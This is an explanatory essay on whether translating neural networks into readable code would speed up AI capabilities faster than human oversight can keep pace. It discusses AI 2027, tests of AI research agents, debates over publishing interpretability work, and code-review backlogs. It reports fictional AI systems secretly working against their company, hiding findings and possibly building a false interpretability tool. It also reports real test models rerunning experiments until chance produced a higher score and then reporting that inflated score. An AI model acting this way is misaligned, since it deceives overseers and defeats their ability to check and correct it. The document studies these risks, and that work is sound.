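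The most detailed version of this idea is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company's AI systems take over its research. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to predict events accurately and did not recommend the events they describe. When they published the scenario, 2027 was the most likely year in their forecast, but their median estimates were later. They say that beyond a certain point they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than people.

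By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any person and secretly works against the company. The story's two endings treat Agent-4's knowledge of itself differently.

In the "race" ending, a committee votes to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4, which had been a tangle of conflicting heuristics, comes to understand its own workings and designs a successor, Agent-5, with much of the network rewritten in "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code". Agent-5 is smarter and faster, and its purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. People can read all the code but cannot understand it. According to one note, Agent-5 might also build a false interpretability tool that gives correct results in every test but reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

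In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about their work, and the copies contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have mostly solved interpretability and hidden its findings, which are complicated but not entirely beyond human understanding. The company shuts it down. Its next system, Safer-1, is a model that reasons in English so that people can follow its thinking, rather than a readable program. This form of oversight reduces capability considerably, as Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

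*AI 2027* explains in an appendix why self-understanding would make an AI system more capable. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to help immediately, so it can get stuck with a poor design. Someone who understood the design could make larger changes. The appendix also suggests building calculators into a language model, which would avoid the delay of calling one as a separate tool. It predicts that the AI system will start with tiny networks, extract efficient algorithms from them, find out which techniques work on larger networks, and then apply those to itself.

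Researchers have taken the first of these steps only in part, since some tiny networks, such as ARC's, remain unexplained. A built-in calculator is a sound idea, given how many heuristics Llama 3 8B needs for simple sums, but adding one may not require interpretability. In *OccamLLM* (2024), Dugan and colleagues trained a small add-on to read a language model's activations and choose an arithmetic operation, which ordinary code then carried out exactly. The combined system got all single-step calculations right, and nobody had to work out how the model did arithmetic on its own.

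### AI systems as AI researchers

An AI system that redesigned itself would have to be good at AI research. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human-designed method that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen SDPO, each received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, on a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Sol's method also slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

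Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, then reported that score, though they acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the result. Researchers had to check everything by hand. Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but even the newer models did not fully solve the task.

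Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found that none of its agents' runs on a training problem produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled published ones. These tests suggest that the models of mid-2026 were better at recombining known ideas than at finding new ones. A redesign like the one in *AI 2027* would need new ideas, because no published method turns a large model into code.

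Other evidence shows AI research speeding up quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the independent evaluator METR, examined log-perplexities that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own code before the models' later training. It found that they fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

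A less dramatic explanation for the jump, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power took effect at the same time. On this view, the jump provides little evidence about AI systems doing research.

METR has also studied Anthropic from the inside. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as the point at which AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said only that it might cross it soon. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human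 help, but that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research.

None of these findings measures the effect of interpretability. Epoch AI's task required a new training method, and the agents did not need to examine a model's weights. OpenAI's figures combine the effects of more computing power, better data and better designs, so an improvement from an extracted program could not be separated from the rest. The findings are evidence about how soon an AI system might be able to do what Agent-4 does, but not about whether translating its weights would make it more capable.

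### Whether to publish interpretability research

Soares concluded that researchers should stop publishing interpretability results openly once they could significantly advance capabilities. He suggested a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely and promise not to use them to build more powerful systems. He also said that keeping ordinary capabilities research private was much more urgent, and that the young field of interpretability needed openness to grow. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* raises the same concern and lists other critics, including Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who asked in 2023 whether researchers should publish mechanistic interpretability at all.

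One commenter replied that secrecy would do more harm than Soares assumed. Interpretability consists partly of tools, and tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, as happened with PyTorch. Secrecy might do little harm if progress depended on one great insight instead. The commenter imagined a standard package for looking inside any model, and expected it to speed up capabilities by perhaps six months over five years. They thought this worth accepting if everyone could then examine their models and did so.

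The reply is stronger for auditing than for research in general. An outside auditor, a regulator or a small developer can check a neural network only with the tools available to them. If only a closed group has those tools, everyone else has to trust that group. But wide access also gives the tools to people who only want a faster model. The commenter expected people to look inside their models to improve them, so the benefit to oversight would be partly a by-product.

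Other readers thought secrecy could backfire, because if cautious researchers withheld their findings, the fastest progress might come from people who believe more capable systems will automatically be safe. Another reader argued that improvements based on interpretability should themselves be interpretable. The H3 layer is a counterexample, since people understood the idea behind it but not the networks they trained with it.

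Companies now face a similar choice when they publish evidence about safety. In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If interpretability had contributed to Anthropic's progress, readers might never learn of it. OpenAI, by contrast, shared its perplexity figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

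### When capability outruns oversight

A translation that people only read cannot make a system faster by itself. It may give them an idea for a better design, as induction heads did, but in that case someone has understood at least part of a network. If the code runs in place of the network, the owner benefits immediately, whether or not anyone understands it. Capability can therefore grow faster than oversight most directly when code does some or all of the network's work.

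Whether translation makes AI systems more capable depends on how quickly people can check the code. Suppose AI agents produce 100,000 lines of replacement code a day, and ten reviewers each read 200 lines an hour for eight hours. The reviewers read 16,000 lines a day, so the backlog grows by 84,000. The owner can slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, losing 84% of their output, or run code that nobody has read. An owner with competitors will be tempted to run the unread code. Machine-checked proofs could keep up with the agents, but only for properties that someone has managed to state.

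Reviewers also need code written in concepts they recognise. They can spot a suspicious line that calls `remove_input_checks`, but they cannot tell, however long they look, whether multiplying component 7 by component 19 is dangerous. They also could not state a safety property in such terms for a solver to prove. Code without readable concepts takes longer to review, so the backlog grows faster.

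People can usually still oversee a system if one of these conditions is missing. VIPER's tree for simplified Pong replaces a network, but it is short, its variables have names, and a solver can check it in seconds. An agent's function for finding a product also has readable names, though an agent that writes thousands of such functions may produce them faster than people can review them. The equations in Qwen replace layers and have no readable variables, but researchers fitted them one layer at a time and gained little speed. The equations did not make the model harder to oversee, because the MLPs they replaced were just as opaque. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* meets all the conditions. Its code runs in place of much of the network, Agent-4 writes that code faster than people can follow, and people cannot understand it when they read it.

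*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a rule that Pachocki has proposed. AI companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which is essentially log-perplexity, and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures in response. But he warns that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss would also not reflect the code that models write to replace calls to themselves, because that code leaves the model's weights, and therefore its loss, unchanged.
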